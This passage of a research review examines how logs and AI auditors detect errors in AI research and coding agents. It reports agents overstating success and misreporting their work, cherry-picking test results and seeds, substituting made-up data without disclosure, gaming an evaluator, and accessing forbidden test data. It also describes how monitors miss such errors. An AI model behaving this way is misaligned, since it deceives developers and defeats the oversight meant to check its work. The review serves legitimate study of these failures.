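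Another possible explanation for the differences is that some agents simply work for longer and leave messier records. Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. To separate running time from other differences, the team fitted the model

R = β₀ + β₁ log h + α + γ + ε

R is the percentage of integrity criteria that a paper passed, and h is the running time in hours. The terms α and γ account for differences between agents and between tasks, and ε is the remaining variation. Without α and γ, the coefficient β₁ is −5.21, so longer runs are associated with lower integrity. With them, it shrinks to −0.61, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.59).

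Lee and colleagues found the same pattern by comparing pairs of runs. When different agents worked on the same problem, the slower one tended to do worse on integrity. When they compared an agent's runs on different problems, running time made no clear difference. Slow agents in this benchmark happen to be weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a median running time of 19.5 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Cutting an agent's running time is therefore unlikely to make its papers more accurate. Lee and colleagues had only 15 runs per agent, though, so they could have missed a small effect.

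### A second judge

The benchmark's pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the original judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven that the original judge had failed.

The original judge's four gradings were unanimous on 90% of the criteria, so repeating them would not have revealed this disagreement, and their consistency doesn't show that they are correct. No person reviewed the criteria on which the two judges disagreed, so nobody knows which judge is closer to an expert's opinion.

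Each judge also graded agents from its own company. Anthropic's agents failed a smaller share of criteria under Claude Opus 5.5 than under the original judge, by 8.6 percentage points. The drop was only 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 points for open-weight agents. This could be favouritism, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents also had little room to improve, because they had failed only 3.5% of criteria under the original judge. Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first. That ranking is better supported than the claim that exactly 21 of 135 papers have integrity, although 30 papers are too few to confirm the ranking.

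### Linked statements that are wrong

A number can come from the right run and still support a false statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) measured how often the cited statements in Kosmos's reports are accurate. Scientists judged whether each of 102 statements from three reports was supported or refuted. They weren't shown the cited code or papers, so they analysed the data themselves or searched the literature.

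The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Type of statement | Rated accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations were the least accurate, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important, and the evaluators noted that its claims were often too strong.

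In one study, Kosmos analyzed data from the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped. It correctly found changes in the chemicals that cells use to build DNA and RNA, but then concluded that the cells were recycling these chemicals rather than making new ones. The data contained only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and ruling out new production would require measuring how fast the cells make it. A link to the code would let a reader confirm the amounts, but the reader would need to know some biochemistry to see that the amounts can't show whether the cells were making new chemicals.

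The 79.4% measures whether statements are true, not whether their citations are correct. Evaluators never saw the citations, so a statement could be rated true even if its link led to the wrong notebook. The instructions for data analysis also did not require exact numbers to match as long as the central idea held, so a misattributed number could pass. The labels from Into the Unknown do test where numbers came from. A paper needs to pass both tests, but neither study measured both on the same claims.

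### Overstated success in coding agents' reports

Agents also make claims about their work that don't involve numbers. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied the messages in which coding agents tell developers what they have done, using conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in public software projects. They looked for cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, and a claim could belong to more than one.

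| Category | Claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A plugin should start normally | It had passed a test with a simulated client, and the real program still hung |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14 | There were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A particular audio component was causing the silence | No test had isolated that component |
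| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The new version was running and healthy | The health check had tested the old version |

Misattributed evidence is rare in Yang and colleagues' study but seems to be the main problem among the unsupported numbers in Into the Unknown. The findings are compatible because Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked only at numbers, while Yang and colleagues looked at every kind of claim. Only 11 of the 339 claims involved a wrong quantity, so a checker for numbers would have missed nearly all the problems the developers noticed.

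The selection of cases also affects the percentages. Developers quickly find out when a program the agent called finished doesn't start, but they may never notice that a test result came from an older version, so claims of success could be overrepresented. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%).

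Agents that overstate their success have often done real work. One agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the developer wanted the work in a contributor's separate copy, and the agent had uploaded it to the main project. A link to the test results would have led to real tests, but they didn't show whether the work was in the right place. A link would have helped more in the health-check case, because the record included the version tested and a reader could have seen that it was the old one.

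Yang and colleagues also built a detector that prompts GPT-6 Astra with the four categories to compare each claim with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The detector's results may somewhat overstate its accuracy, since the team that designed the categories also decided which claims were unfaithful. Some of its false alarms occurred because it required too much evidence. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although that installation command normally creates it.

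Research agents overstate completion in similar ways. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs from Into the Unknown and found that in 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient when checking its own work. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings each, but the launch script included only one setting for each. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run on the script's list had finished. All of them had, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Only a comparison with the original plan would have revealed the four missing experiments.

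## Experiments on whether logs help reviewers find errors

Someone who read only that paper might not have been able to tell that the four experiments were missing. Other errors are visible in the paper itself, and the logs may not help reviewers find those. Researchers measure how much the records help by taking work with known errors, giving one auditor the paper alone and another the paper plus the records, and counting the errors each finds.

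### Four flaws in an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four flaws in research by Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing flattering metrics, and post-hoc selection. They invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, so that no language model could have read about it.

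Each example in the task is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether a sequence is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "the number of squares is even". The agent must build a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because Luo and colleagues generated the data themselves, they controlled its difficulty and knew the best score to expect from an honest method.

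In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed under random five-letter names. Each name appeared with a best previous score, which was lower for harder datasets. Agent Laboratory named datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it chose the first four on the list, although the order changed from run to run. The AI Scientist named datasets in 350 of 1,000 research ideas. When it could see the previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not.

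To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that knew the hidden rule should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests that it had seen the test labels. They found no such leakage in 20 runs of each system. The AI Scientist did exceed these limits in five runs, three times with a score of 100%, but this was because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose the change in either paper. The AI Scientist also sometimes left the change out of its papers.

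The test for flattering metrics used two equally valid measures of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to sequences with more distinct shapes:

SWA = Σ Cₛ(i) · correct(i) / Σ Cₛ(i)

Cₛ(i) is the number of distinct shapes in sequence i, and correct(i) is 1 if the program classified the sequence correctly and 0 if not. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the number of distinct colours instead. Luo and colleagues could make SWA the lower score by flipping the labels of sequences with all four shapes, or CWA by flipping those with all four colours. An agent that chose measures to improve its reported results would report the higher score, but neither system did this consistently. Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs whose instructions listed SWA first, even when it was the lower score. The AI Scientist reported other measures, such as its training loss, instead of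 SWA or CWA in 16 of 40 runs.

Post-hoc selection was the clearest failure. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the same one was best on the training, validation and test data. (Validation data is data set aside for choosing between models.) They ran each system's own selection step to pick one experiment, then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and ran the step again. A system that ignored test scores would choose as before. But the rate at which The AI Scientist picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores rose from 0% to 49% of 200 trials, and Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

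A researcher could defend some of these switches, since a model that does well in validation and badly on the test data looks suspicious. Even so, choosing by test score makes the reported score too high, because the chosen model's score is partly due to luck. Readers of the paper see only the chosen model, not the ones it was picked over.

### The same projects with and without logs

Luo and colleagues then built an auditor from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They told the auditor which flaw to look for and gave it written rules for recognising that flaw. In one condition the auditor received only the paper, and in the other it also received the logs and code.

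They report accuracy, the share of projects the auditor classified correctly, and F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the auditor's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of flawed projects that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect auditor and low if either precision or recall is low. When half the projects are flawed, an auditor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.67. A high F1 therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

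With the paper alone, accuracy was 51% and F1 was 0.48, both close to chance. With the logs and code as well, accuracy rose to 74% and F1 to 0.75.

| Flaw | Paper alone: found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: found | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
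| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The poor result with the paper alone is partly due to the experiment's design. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For leakage, they edited the code to mix test data into the training data and altered the logs to match. They do not mention editing the papers, and if the papers were unchanged, the auditor had nothing to find in them. The comparison is still relevant to peer review, because real leakage often leaves no sign in a paper either. However, it does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor received both or neither.

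The false alarms would matter more in practice than in this test. If one project in ten had a given flaw, then out of 1,000 projects the auditor with full access would flag 78 of the 100 flawed ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper by an AI system. At these rates, a person would still have to check each alarm.

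### Records organised for an auditor

Luo and colleagues' auditor received whatever logs the two systems produced. DiscoveryAgent, a system from a Stanford-led team, keeps its records in a form meant for auditing. A person can choose or rewrite the hypothesis before each round of research. Within a round, a director agent tests the hypothesis by sending queries, one at a time, to agents that write code or search the literature.

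*DiscoveryAgent* describes a checkpoint tree organised by round and then by query. Each query's checkpoint contains the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report at that point, the settings, and a readable summary of the request and its result. Each round also has a log, with copies of the round's report from before and after the system merged it into long-term memory. The code, data and figures are under version control, and each saved version is labelled with its round and query number. An auditor can therefore look up what the agents knew and which files existed at a given step.

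A separate audit agent answers questions about these records. Its standard form can read and search the files but has no tools for editing them. Another form can rerun analyses, but it writes its output to a separate folder so that new work doesn't mix with the original.

To test the records, the developers had DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent each build a program that classifies variable stars. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditing model then labelled each claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain".

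GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three auditing models, reached an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raised one false alarm would score 0.96.

The second figure makes the report-only auditor look worse than it was. Labelling every claim "misrepresented" would have scored 0.67. The auditor scored lower because only that label counted as a detection, so answering "uncertain" about a corrupted claim counted as a miss. Yet "uncertain" is usually the right answer about a changed number for someone who has only the report. The drop shows that the auditor could not confirm the errors without the records, not that it wrongly believed the claims.

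The auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, even though those records often contained the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of the corrupted claims because the evidence was hard to find or match to the claim.

| System | Corrupted claim | Where the evidence was | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one colour filter raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | In a separate output that the dataset summary only pointed to | 3 of 6 |
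| Kosmos | Rate of confusion between two rare star types lowered from 43% to 34% | Inside a notebook's output, not in the main results table | 5 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Inflated F1 scores for rare star types | In summaries that mixed scores from different versions of the model | 7 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Missing warning that the same data served to choose the model and to evaluate it | Spread across separate experiments | 0 of 3 |

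In the last case, no single file contradicts the report. The auditor has to notice that the agent used the validation data to choose a model, notice elsewhere that it used the same data for the final score, and realise that the report should mention this. An evidence link would help with the first two cases, where the correct number is in one place, but it would not obviously help with a missing warning, because the report has no sentence to attach the link to.

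The experiment can't show that the checkpoint tree caused the difference, because the three systems did different work and made different claims. DiscoveryAgent also writes a summary of its findings after each round, which may help an auditor as much as the tree does. The developers did check whether DiscoveryAgent's errors were simply easier to detect. Other models rated how hard each corrupted claim was to detect, without knowing which system it came from, and auditors still found a larger share of DiscoveryAgent's errors at the same level of difficulty.

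### Eight reviewers with an hour each

DiscoveryAgent's developers also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They generated a paper from an unfinished run on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and had language models suggest errors to plant in it. They dropped the easiest errors, the duplicates and those nearly impossible to find in the time allowed, which left 36 errors.

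Eight participants, randomly divided into two groups of four, had one hour to review this paper. One group had the paper and the code, could search the code for keywords, and was told not to use AI tools. The other group had the paper, the code, the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| Measure | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
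| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |

*DiscoveryAgent* gives two headline figures from this study. The group with the audit agent found "14 times" as many planted errors per person as the other group (3.50 against 0.25). The proportion of reported problems that were planted errors was about nine times as high (42.4% against 4.8%). The second ratio is smaller because the group with the audit agent also reported more problems overall.

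The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them, so both ratios depend on that one success. If they had found two, the first ratio would have been seven. The audit agent's advantage is large for such a small study, but its size is very uncertain.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the logs, because one group had both the logs and an AI assistant while the other had neither. Reading a large codebase in an hour without AI help is hard, so the assistant may account for most of the difference. A third group with the code and an ordinary coding agent would have helped separate the two effects. Some planted errors contradicted only the agent's logs, which the group without checkpoints could not see.

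Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found about a tenth of the planted errors. The 19 reported problems that matched no planted error may include both real mistakes by DiscoveryAgent and false alarms, but the developers did not count how many there were of each. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the numbers. If the reviewer had not challenged the claim, they might have reported a mistake that did not exist.

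### Fixed checks and false alarms

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured false alarms more systematically. Dong's system, CrossAudit, combines fixed checks run by a program with an auditing model from a different company than the model that did the work. Dong preregistered the studies, writing down the hypotheses and analysis methods before making any model calls.

The first experiments used short general-purpose programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed a set of visible tests. Some of them failed further tests that neither the writing model nor the auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw. These faulty programs were hard cases, since they had already passed the visible tests. The auditor caught about 11% of them when it read each program once. When it read each program eight separate times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading reported a problem, it caught 30%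 of the faulty programs but also flagged 16% of the correct ones.

On scientific code, the wording of the task affected false alarms even more. Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps and tests each step separately. When the instructions described the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the faulty steps and 69% of the correct ones over eight readings. Some objections were only that one step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions described the individual step, the auditor flagged 73% of the faulty steps and 36% of the correct ones in the same code. An auditor of a research agent can make the same mistake if it is given the agent's full goal but not the limits of the part it is checking.

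"Correct" here means the code passes the benchmark's tests, some of which are wrong or too weak. In a sample of 20 false alarms, some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions.

Dong, whose study comes closest to testing evidence links, built 74 small packages from working SciCode programs. Each package contained the program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a report that gave the source of every number. Each had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, results file and log contradicted each other. The other 25 were fabrications, in which all three contained the same wrong value, either 1,000 times too large or 5% off.

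The program that compared each number with its source flagged all 49 contradictions, none of the 25 fabrications, and nothing in the clean versions. The auditing model flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the report gave a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 1,000, and the model calculated that it should be 1. A later review, also by a model, judged 21 of the 23 objections sound and attributed the other two to wrong calculations.

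These fabrications were possible only because the false value was also in the log. A log that the agent can't write to would have exposed them. Rerunning the program also caught every fault except the four in which an output close to zero changed by less than the allowed tolerance. The auditing model did well partly because the calculations were small enough to do by hand, so it may not do as well on results that take hours of training to compute.

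The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean versions, and eight of these alarms were correct. For instance, some reports contained a false sentence about where the program's inputs came from, which Dong had written into the packages by mistake. Without a review of every alarm, the study would have counted these eight as errors by the auditor.

The third study tested 280 small tables of scientific data, half of them with a planted fault. A program with rules drawn from the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables, the auditing model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The program raised no false alarms and the model raised four. The model caught some faults that the rules did not cover. For example, it flagged one table because three atoms with radii spread over 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres, and the planted fault was a change of units.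 But it caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows or the 20 in which the column to be predicted was out of order, because finding these faults requires comparing many rows.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the code in the other studies, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. In at least 48 of those 67, it made a claim that the file plainly contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows, so an auditor with full access to the evidence can still misread it. In Dong's studies, models rather than people judged all the findings, and one of those models was the agent that had designed the experiments.

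### Showing the agent its own evidence

Logs could also help before anyone writes a report, by stopping the agent from making a false claim. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents whose tasks had become impossible without outside help. For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a file it has no permission to change.

A monitoring program checked the agent's tool outputs for signs of such a barrier. For example, if the agent's edit failed, a listing showed that the administrator owned the file, and the system denied the agent's attempt to change the permissions, the monitor reminded the agent of these three events. It also prompted the agent to consider what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. It did not tell the agent to verify its work.

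The trial used one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 102 software tasks with five different barriers each. This gave 510 pairs of runs, with reminders in one run of each pair. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued. Reminders increased requests for help from 16% to 43% of runs, and working fixes from 8% to 22%.

Agents could end a run by declaring their work verified. Chen and colleagues counted this claim as unsupported if the agent had not run a relevant check after its last code change. Up to when an agent finished or asked for help, unsupported claims fell from 13 to 5 of 510 runs (p = 0.035). Over the whole runs, including work after the barrier was gone, they rose from 22 to 32 (p = 0.156). Neither comparison is strong evidence, because these were secondary tests without correction for multiple comparisons.

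The reversal probably occurred because agents resume work after asking for help. An agent that asks for help stops without claiming success, so more requests mean fewer false claims at that stage, but the agent can still make one after it resumes. Without reminders, 9 of the 83 resumed runs ended with an unsupported claim (11%). With reminders, 27 of 217 did (12%). The reminders increased the number of resumed runs, but there is no sign that they made the agents more careful about claiming verification.

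The counts are uncertain because an AI assistant labelled the claims after seeing the overall results, and no independent person checked its labels. In the larger experiment that preceded this trial, 5,674 runs across eight models included a claim that the work was verified. Chen and colleagues had established whether that claim was true in only 54 of those runs, with 37 true and 17 false, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%.

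### Planted errors and agents' own errors

Researchers plant errors so that they know what an auditor should find, but planted errors may be easier to find than the errors agents make themselves. When DiscoveryAgent's developers changed a number in a report, the original number stayed in the records, so an auditor who looked in the right place would always see a contradiction. An agent's own error may leave no such contradiction. Nearly all the submissions in Into the Unknown also had inadequate files or records, which can leave an auditor with no record to compare a claim with.

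The mix of planted errors also differs from the mix in agents' papers. DiscoveryAgent's developers used eight types of corruption, none of which was misattribution, but misattribution seems to be the main problem among the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled in agents' papers. The auditor's F1 of 0.965 on planted errors therefore gives little idea of how often it would catch misattributed numbers.

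Luo and colleagues added only some of their flaws by hand, so their results allow a rough comparison between planted flaws and those that occurred in the agents' own work. With logs and code, their auditor correctly judged 80% of the projects for leakage and 73.5% for metric misuse, the two planted flaws. For the other two, it correctly judged 72.5% for convenient benchmarks and 70% for post-hoc selection. The gap is small, and the flaws differ in other ways, so planting may not be the cause.

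Tests with planted errors also tend to understate auditors' precision. Experimenters usually treat everything except the planted errors as correct, so they count any genuine mistake an auditor finds as a false alarm. Dong's auditor would have been penalized this way for the eight correct alarms. The proportion of errors is also artificial. Half the claims or projects were faulty in several of these tests, and an auditor that expects many errors may raise too many alarms on ordinary work.

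One way to avoid these problems is to have experts label errors in unaltered work, as Fei and colleagues did to test their judge. But experts also miss an unknown number of errors.

The audit agents in DiscoveryAgent have also found mistakes that nobody planted, including a download of forbidden test data. In a genetics study, one found that the system had grouped genes into families because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD", which undermined that round's conclusion. The records were complete and accurate and showed exactly which rule the system had used, but a person had to know that genes whose names begin with the same letters don't necessarily belong to the same family.

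## Errors that remain when every result is logged and reruns

Rerunning that genetics analysis would have produced the same gene families and the same mistaken conclusion. A perfect evidence link can settle the first three of the five questions about a reported result, but not whether the run measured the right thing, whether the agent chose its runs fairly, or whether the conclusion follows. Detailed records can make such errors discoverable, because anyone can inspect the evidence, but to what extent depends on the error.

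### The best of 20 runs

Suppose run 14, the source of the 87.3%, was one of 20 runs of the same code with different random seeds. Over many seeds, the method averages 85.4% with a standard deviation of one point, so about two-thirds of runs score between 84.4% and 86.4%. The agent reports run 14 because it scored highest. The log contains the score, the link leads to run 14, and a rerun with seed 3 gives 87.3% again. Someone who trains the classifier with a new seed should still expect 85.4%, which is 1.9 points less than the paper reports.

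Getting 87.3% this way takes no unusual luck. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n runs is

E(best of n) = μ + cₙσ

Here cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Since σ is one point in this example, cₙ is also the expected excess in points.

| Runs tried | Expected excess | Expected best score | Chance that at least one run beats 86.5% |
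|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.4% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.16 points | 86.6% | 52% |
| 20 | 1.87 points | 87.3% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 points | 87.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last column compares against the rival method, which is better, averaging 86.5%. In 20 runs, the worse method almost always produces one that seems to beat it. The excess grows slowly after the first few runs. Five runs already give nearly half the excess of 100, so an agent can mislead its readers without a large search.

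The usual error bar does not account for choosing one run from 20 seeds. Run 14 classified 8,731 of 10,000 reviews correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86.7% to 88.0%. That interval reflects only chance in which reviews ended up in the test set, and the method's real average lies well below it.

InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), a study published by the research organisation Epoch AI, found similar behaviour. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's scope.

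Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the results more than choosing one run for all of them. Suppose there are four datasets, each with independent noise of one point. If the agent picks the run with the best average across all four, that average is too high by about 0.9 points, because some of the noise cancels out. If it picks the best run for each dataset, the average is too high by 1.9 points, and no single model achieves all the results in the table.

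Owen's agents chose among repeated runs, whereas the systems Luo and colleagues tested used test scores to choose among different experiments. In both cases, the reported number was actually measured in a run.

### Records that would expose the selection

Five runs with new seeds would be enough to reveal the problem. Their average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so it would typically fall about four standard errors below 87.3%. Finding out which of the two methods is better takes more runs, about 13 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 85.4% and 86.5%. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, detecting an upgrade of the underlying model took about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113.

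Rerunning with new seeds only removes luck that comes from the seeds. If the 20 runs had used different settings, the winning settings might partly suit the peculiarities of these 10,000 test reviews, and they would keep that advantage in every rerun on the same reviews. Only tests on new data would reveal it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents tuned their code on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two-thirds on a later year's data, though some of that drop may reflect real changes between the years.

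When an agent reports one seed out of 20 runs, a complete record can expose the selection without any new runs if it includes a list of all 20 and a selection rule fixed in advance. Without the rule, the agent can still say afterwards that the other 19 runs were preliminary, and without the list, nobody can check that a rule such as "report the average over all seeds" was applied to every seed. An expert who reads only the paper might ask why it gives one seed and no standard deviation, but couldn't know how many other runs there were.

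Waks and Glocker describe how an error can arise without any false entry in the log. If the plan doesn't say how many seeds to use or which comparison counts, the agent can make those choices after seeing the data.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes an example of such a rule in its experimental protocol for comparing algorithms that train neural networks. The protocol fixes in advance how to combine the results and counts failed runs, including those in which training diverges or the output is not a valid number, so nobody may drop a failed seed and average the rest. Once the search has produced a candidate, the final evaluation trains it again from scratch in test environments that stay sealed until then. In the classifier example, the search could still pick run 14, but the reported score would come from a new run and have an expected value of 85.4%.

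Averaging over seeds doesn't rule out false positives when an agent tries many changes. Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a language model in fewer steps. To count as a record, a change had to bring the mean validation loss below 3.28 and pass the rulebook's significance test, so one lucky run wasn't enough. But the agents kept searching, because their instructions were to never stop and to keep beating the current best. If a test wrongly accepts one useless change in 100, an agent that tries 500 useless changes will have about five accepted. Readers therefore need to see the rejected changes to judge the accepted ones.

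Good records can also keep an agent from being misled by its own results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes notes on an agent that was fine-tuning a model to follow instructions more reliably. The original model scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts. The agent then got 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, which looked like progress, but the standard error was 0.07, larger than the apparent gain. The agent switched to the full test, where the standard error was 0.021. According to the notes, all the fine-tuned versions were worse than the original. The agent had recorded the change, the reason for it and the score for each of its 15 experiments, so a reader could follow how the conclusion changed. If it had stopped at the 50-prompt sample, it could have claimed an improvement, linked the claim to a real log entry and still been wrong.

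The same selection can happen with whole papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that developers can submit many generated papers to a conference, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 such papers have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Yamada and colleagues avoided this problem by stating that they had submitted three papers and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. No run log would show how many papers were submitted or rejected, because the selection happens after the research is over.

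### A valid score for a scrambled table

In one of the five tasks in the audit by Meng and colleagues, a program sends the rows of a table to a language model one after another. If two consecutive rows begin with the same text, the server can reuse its work on that text. The agent has to arrange the table so that consecutive rows share as much opening text as possible, and the evaluator scores the result from 0 to 1.

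An honest solution might put a column with many repeated values first. A dishonest one can move individual values. Suppose a table of phones has these two rows:

| | Colour | Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Orange | Nokia |
| Row 2 | Black | Orange |

The two rows start with different values whichever column comes first. Moving "Orange" to the front of both rows makes them start alike and raises the score, but the first column then contains a colour in the first row and a company in the second. A model that reads the table will take the second phone to be orange.

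A solver by AI-Researcher moved values between columns in this way, and the audit's model judges flagged it. A solver by DeepScientist did the same thing less visibly, by ordering the columns differently in each block of rows and then applying the original column names to every block before joining them. The evaluator checked the number of rows and the total number of characters, but not whether each value was still in its own column. It gave the solver a score of 0.697, and the paper passed the check on scores. Only two of the five judges flagged the solver, one short of a majority. The ScientistOne solver used the same exploit and only one judge flagged it, so the audit counted a violation for only one of the three systems.

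Majority voting works for errors that most judges can see. If each of five judges independently has a 40% chance of noticing an exploit, at least three will notice it only 32% of the time, but at least one will do so 92% of the time. If the chance is 20%, these figures fall to 6% and 67%. Two papers are too few to estimate these chances, but the arithmetic suggests having a person review every solver that any judge flags, although this would produce more false alarms.

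Protecting the evaluator from the agent doesn't prevent this kind of error. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that measures every score outside the files its agents can edit. On one task, the surrounding program times each run and rejects any that miss a required accuracy. On another, agents aren't allowed to change the code that reads the score, and the system inspects their edits for attempts to do so. An agent therefore can't print a better score or claim a false running time. The DeepScientist solver didn't need to do either, because the official evaluator itself produced the 0.697.

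Meng and colleagues discovered the error, but four of the five judges passed the ScientistOne solver. A fuller trace would have added little, since the renaming was already in the code that the judges read. A rerun on the same evaluator gives the same score. An independent evaluator could catch the exploit by comparing each value's column before and after, or by asking a model questions about the table and checking the answers. An expert who knows what the columns are for could also catch it.

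### Test answers within reach

Detailed logs help most when an agent has accessed test data. The audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* found that the system had accessed the test set while developing a model. A model trained with that advantage gets the same inflated score on every rerun, and all its evidence links work, but the trace shows that the agent opened data it was not supposed to use. The developers located the research round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions on the system's working environment and repeated the affected research. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project, because they couldn't have told which later findings depended on the leak.

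Kosmos, too, has retrieved a benchmark's labels. An agent can do this easily when the benchmark is public and the agent can search the web, and the final code may not show it if the agent fetched the file with a separate command. The log therefore has to cover downloads and file access as well as training runs. An auditor also has to check whether the agent accessed the test set, and has to know which file that was, because the log of a long project contains many legitimate downloads.

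Even a small leak can change which system scores higher. In classifying variable stars, DiscoveryAgent's model reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the seven star types) of 86.23%, and Kosmos's reached 85.12%. The 1.11-point difference was not statistically significant, and a leak that raised the lower score by slightly more than that would reverse such a ranking.

A language model may have read a benchmark's answers, or a paper that solves the problem, during its training, before the log begins. The agent then seems to discover something that it partly remembers, and its trace contains no forbidden download. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes adding interventions to research audits instead of relying on scores and records of past work. Replicating results on data collected after the model's training would also help, as would asking questions whose answers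 nobody has published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used such questions.

### Disagreement over what a cheating run counts for

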